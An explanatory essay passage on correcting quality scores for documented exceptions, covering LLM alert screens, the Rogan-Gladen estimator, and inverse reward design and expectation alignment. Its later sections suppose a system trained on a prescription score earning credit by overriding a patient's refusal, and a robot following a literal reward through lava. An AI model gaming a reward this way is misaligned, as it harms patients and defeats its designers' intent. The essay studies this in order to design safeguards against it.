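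Doctors who face too many alerts may stop giving reasons for overriding them. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 38% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43%. When they typed a reason instead, 68% of the entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC". Yet pharmacists who checked 307 overrides judged 79% appropriate, so the doctors usually had a good reason that the field did not record.

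Even a well-used code can lose detail. *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* lists Scotland's categories for excusing patients from measures of chronic disease care. One category, "informed dissent", covers both patients who decline a treatment and those who refuse to attend a review after three invitations. If a patient has several reasons to be excused, the statistics count only the first, so the invented patient would appear for her bleed or her refusal, but not both.

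People also neglect a field when filling it in makes no difference to their own work. At a UK police force, control-room staff can tag an incident as involving mental ill health. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) compared these tags with the written logs of 2,977 incidents. A language model found strong evidence of mental ill health in 361 logs, but 220 of those had no tag. Police contacts said that staff apply tags unevenly under pressure, and that a tag is unlikely to change the immediate response. Paying people to fill in a field can solve this, but it also rewards weak entries.

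### Holding back an action without changing the score

A hospital can also let a model read the notes and stop an action, but not change the score. If the model finds the invented patient's refusal, the software doesn't prescribe warfarin or prompt anyone else to. The measure still counts her as "reason not given" until a person enters the exception. Doctors therefore can't improve the score by writing for the model, though they might still write something to silence an annoying alert.

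Savage, Wang and Shieh (2023), in *A Large Language Model Screening Tool to Target Patients*, tested a hold of this kind on an alert that prompts doctors to prescribe an anticoagulant to prevent leg clots. The drug is dangerous for patients who are already bleeding. Two physicians labeled the admission notes of 1,100 intensive-care patients who were not on an anticoagulant. The researchers used 800 notes to train and tune a small language model, BioMed-RoBERTa, and tested it on the other 300.

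| | Patients with active bleeding | Patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | 24 | 216 |
| Alert withheld | 48 | 12 |

The model identified 67% of the bleeding patients and correctly cleared 95% of the others. If every patient got an alert, 76% of the alerts would suit the patient. Limiting alerts to the patients the model cleared would raise that share to 90%.

These two kinds of error differ in how much harm they can do. When the software wrongly withholds an alert, the doctor can still order the drug, as before the alert existed. When the model misses a bleed, the software prompts the doctor to give a drug that could make the bleeding worse. If a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a wrongly withheld alert, the 24 missed bleeds are as bad as 240 wrongly withheld alerts, and there were only 12 of those. The hospital should then set the model to flag possible bleeds more readily, even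 if catching another 12 means losing up to 120 more good alerts.

The screen is still better than alerting everyone, which would have sent alerts for all 72 bleeding patients. But if the hospital let the software order the drug itself, 10% of its orders would go to bleeding patients. That is just above the 9% break-even point calculated earlier for a drug whose harm is ten times its benefit.

For other alerts, withholding is the more dangerous mistake. Savage and colleagues advise against using such a screen for drug-interaction warnings, which they think the hospital should keep sending to everyone.

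A hold also protects only patients with the exception it looks for. The model was trained to find active bleeding, so a bleed two years ago should not have triggered the hold, and the alert would have gone out for the invented patient. The model also read only the first 2,000 characters of each note. Reasons for not prescribing can be especially hard for software to find. Newer language models read much better than the older text-mining system described in *Automating Quality Measures for Heart Failure Using Natural Language Processing*, which found 99.2% of the recommended heart drugs in veterans' records but only 26.9% of the documented reasons for not prescribing them.

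A hold does not change the objective, so whenever the hold failed, a system trained on the prescription score would still earn credit for overriding a refusal.

### Correcting a total from a random sample

To compare two clinics, or two versions of a program, a hospital needs to know how many patients have a valid exception, but not which ones. It can have a model read every note, have people read a random sample, and use the sample to correct the model's total. The sample should include apparent passes as well as failures, since reviewing only failures can only raise a score. Walsh and colleagues drew equal numbers of passes and failures at each site. This provides enough of both, but the analyst then has to weight the results by the real proportions of passes and failures before calculating error rates.

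Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the standard correction. A reader's positive reports consist of the true cases it finds and the non-cases it reports by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

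Suppose a model reports a valid exception for 20% of 1,000 untreated patients, and the sample shows that its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 92%. The corrected rate is

(0.20 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.82 = 14.6%

About 146 patients have an exception, and the model found about 132 of them. The other 68 or so of its 200 reports are wrong, but the formula can't identify which ones. A hospital can use the result to correct a clinic's score, but not to label a training example or decide whether to restart one woman's warfarin.

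Most of the effort goes into human reading. Suppose the model reads 10,000 notes, and people label 100 patients with an exception and 100 without to measure its errors. By the variance formula in Edwards and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval around 14.6% would run from about 9% to 20%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so having the model read more notes would barely narrow the interval.

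With fewer labels, the correction can become useless. In an HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 5.3% of pregnant women tested positive, and the correction lowers this to 2.4%. But the specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% if that person had tested negative, and below zero if one more person had tested positive. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports results below zero for three of four language models, on a dataset where the specificity depended on three labels.

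Relins and Birks used a related correction on the police logs. They reviewed 250 passages and calculated how often each of the model's labels needed changing. The correction lowered the share of incidents with any sign of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share with any sign of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%. The model had treated almost any mention of a person away from home, such as in a hotel or a hospital, as possible homelessness. They conclude that the totals are defensible but took a lot of work, and that the model is wrong about individual incidents too often for its labels to be used in operational decisions.

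These corrections assume the human reviewer is right. In *Validity of Medical Record Abstraction and Electronic Health Record–Generated Reports*, Homco, Carabin and colleagues (2020) instead used a statistical model in which both the fields and the chart reviewers could be wrong. They applied it to a random sample of 621 patients at 21 Oklahoma practices, including patients who had passed the measure.

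| Measure | Score from fields | Score from chart review | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about smoking and offered help to quit | 75.4% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Blood pressure under control | 75.1% | 80.6% | 75.0% |

The adjusted smoking score is closer to the chart review, but the adjusted blood pressure score is almost the same as the score from the fields. The project's target was 80%, so the practices would have met it for blood pressure by chart review but missed it after adjustment. The adjustment relies partly on experts' guesses about error rates, and the samples for these two measures were small (115 and 126 patients), so the adjusted scores are uncertain too.

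### When error rates change

The Rogan-Gladen correction still works if exceptions become more or less common, provided the reader's error rates stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the correction's bias stayed close to zero when the share of correct answers changed.

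The correction fails if the error rates change. Suppose a second clinic has the same true rate of exceptions, 14.6%, but its notes contain more stock phrases that confuse the model, so specificity there is only 84%. The model would report exceptions for 26.8% of patients. If the hospital applied the first clinic's error rates, the corrected figure would be 23.0%, and the clinics would seem to differ by more than 8 points despite having the same true rate.

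*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this kind of error grows as the formula's denominator shrinks. The denominator is 0.82 in the example, and if it were 0.41, the same mismatch would produce twice the error. In one of Fiedler's tests, reusing error rates across two language models made the better one appear confidently worse. A hospital would therefore need a separate sample for each clinic, and a new one whenever the model or the way doctors write changes. Even these samples may not catch gaming, because a reviewer who sees only the note may accept the same weak excuse as the model.

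### Treating the objective as evidence

The designs so far add a missing fact that somebody has already recognized as important. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to make a system cautious about facts its designer never considered. The method treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the goal, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. For example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests it on maps of grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. If it follows the written reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

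Inverse reward design works in four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that produces good behavior in the training environment.
2. The system assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better its results there. The probability is proportional to exp(βV), where V is how good the resulting behavior is under the true goal and β is how skilled the designer is.
3. The system uses Bayes' rule to work backward from the written reward to a range of possible true goals.
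4. It draws a sample of those goals and picks the plan whose worst result across the sample is best.

No training map had lava, so goals that punish, reward or ignore it all fit the written reward equally well. The robot plans for the worst case, in which lava is terrible, so it goes around the lava.

The same reasoning can apply to a refusal. Suppose a designer wrote "one point per prescription" after testing on records without any refusals. That reward fits a goal in which refusals don't matter as well as it fits one in which overriding them is penalized. When a note mentions a refusal, prescribing is worth 1 under the first goal and, say, −3 under the second, while not prescribing is worth 0 under both, so the cautious choice is not to prescribe.

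But the system would be just as unsure about a note that a patient prefers morning appointments, and might withhold her drug for no reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They suggest using the uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

Medical records raise a further problem, because the designer's test records probably contained refusals in notes that the designer never read. A system built to assume that the designer had considered those notes would treat overriding refusals as acceptable. The system therefore needs a model of which facts the designer could see and which rewards the designer could have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) formally models the designer as choosing from a set of available options. If no field for refusals existed, no available reward could have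 penalized overriding them, so the lack of a penalty is not evidence that the designer didn't care about refusals.

The system also has to distinguish the new fact from familiar ones. In a harder version of the test, the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, but it still mostly avoided the lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because it then had to infer the goal, and how uncertain to be about it, from those categories. Coding every patient without an anticoagulant as "no prescription" could likewise make a refusal harder for the system to detect.

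### Asking about what the user expected

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that there may be no true reward to recover, because people write rewards for the world as they believe it to be. In their example, a user wants a robot to reach a safe state but has mixed up two switches. Any reward that works under the user's mistaken beliefs will lead the robot to the unsafe state. The user's expectation that the robot will end up safe still applies in the real world.

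Their method looks for these expectations:

1. Start with a description of the world as the user believes it to be, and find the best plans for the written reward in that world.
2. List the states that all of those plans reach, which might be goals, and the states that none of them reach, which might be forbidden.
3. Look for a plan in the real world that reaches every possible goal and avoids everything that might be forbidden.
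4. If there is no such plan, ask the user about the states that cause the conflict, update the lists and try again.

Suppose the user believed that no untreated patient had declined the drug. Under that belief, no plan would lead to prescribing against a refusal, and the system would treat that outcome as possibly forbidden. Leaving the invented patient untreated would conflict with the apparent goal of a prescription for everyone at risk, so the system would ask whether it had to avoid overriding refusals. One answer could settle all similar cases. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's finding that people can gain from an incomplete objective if they keep updating it.

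The system might never ask the question, though. If the description of the user's beliefs had only one "prescribed" state for both willing and unwilling patients, every good plan would reach that state and the system would have no reason to ask. Someone also has to write that description and answer the questions correctly. With thousands of kinds of facts in notes, there could be far too many questions.

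Both papers tested their methods on robots moving around simulated grids, not on real records. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's tests, the method asked between one and 14 questions on average, depending on the grid, and the program itself supplied the correct answers. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated at least one expectation in most of the tests, but it was not allowed to ask questions.

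### Combining holds, codes and samples

Until someone tests those methods on records, a hospital could combine the other three designs. Of the 1,000 untreated patients in the earlier example, the model reported exceptions for 200. The software could hold the drug for all 200 and show each patient's doctor the sentence the model found. The doctor would confirm or reject the exception, and only a confirmed exception would get a code and change the score. Doctors would check 200 charts instead of 1,000 and could catch the 68 wrong reports.

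The 14 or 15 exceptions that the model missed would be among the other 800 patients and make up just under 2% of that group. A random sample of 100 of those patients' charts should contain about two exceptions. If reviewers found ten, the hospital would know that the model or the notes had changed and could stop acting on the flags.

The weak point is the doctor's confirmation, which could become as automatic as "physician approved override" did in the Saudi hospitals. The random sample should therefore include some confirmed exceptions, checked by someone other than the doctor who confirmed them.
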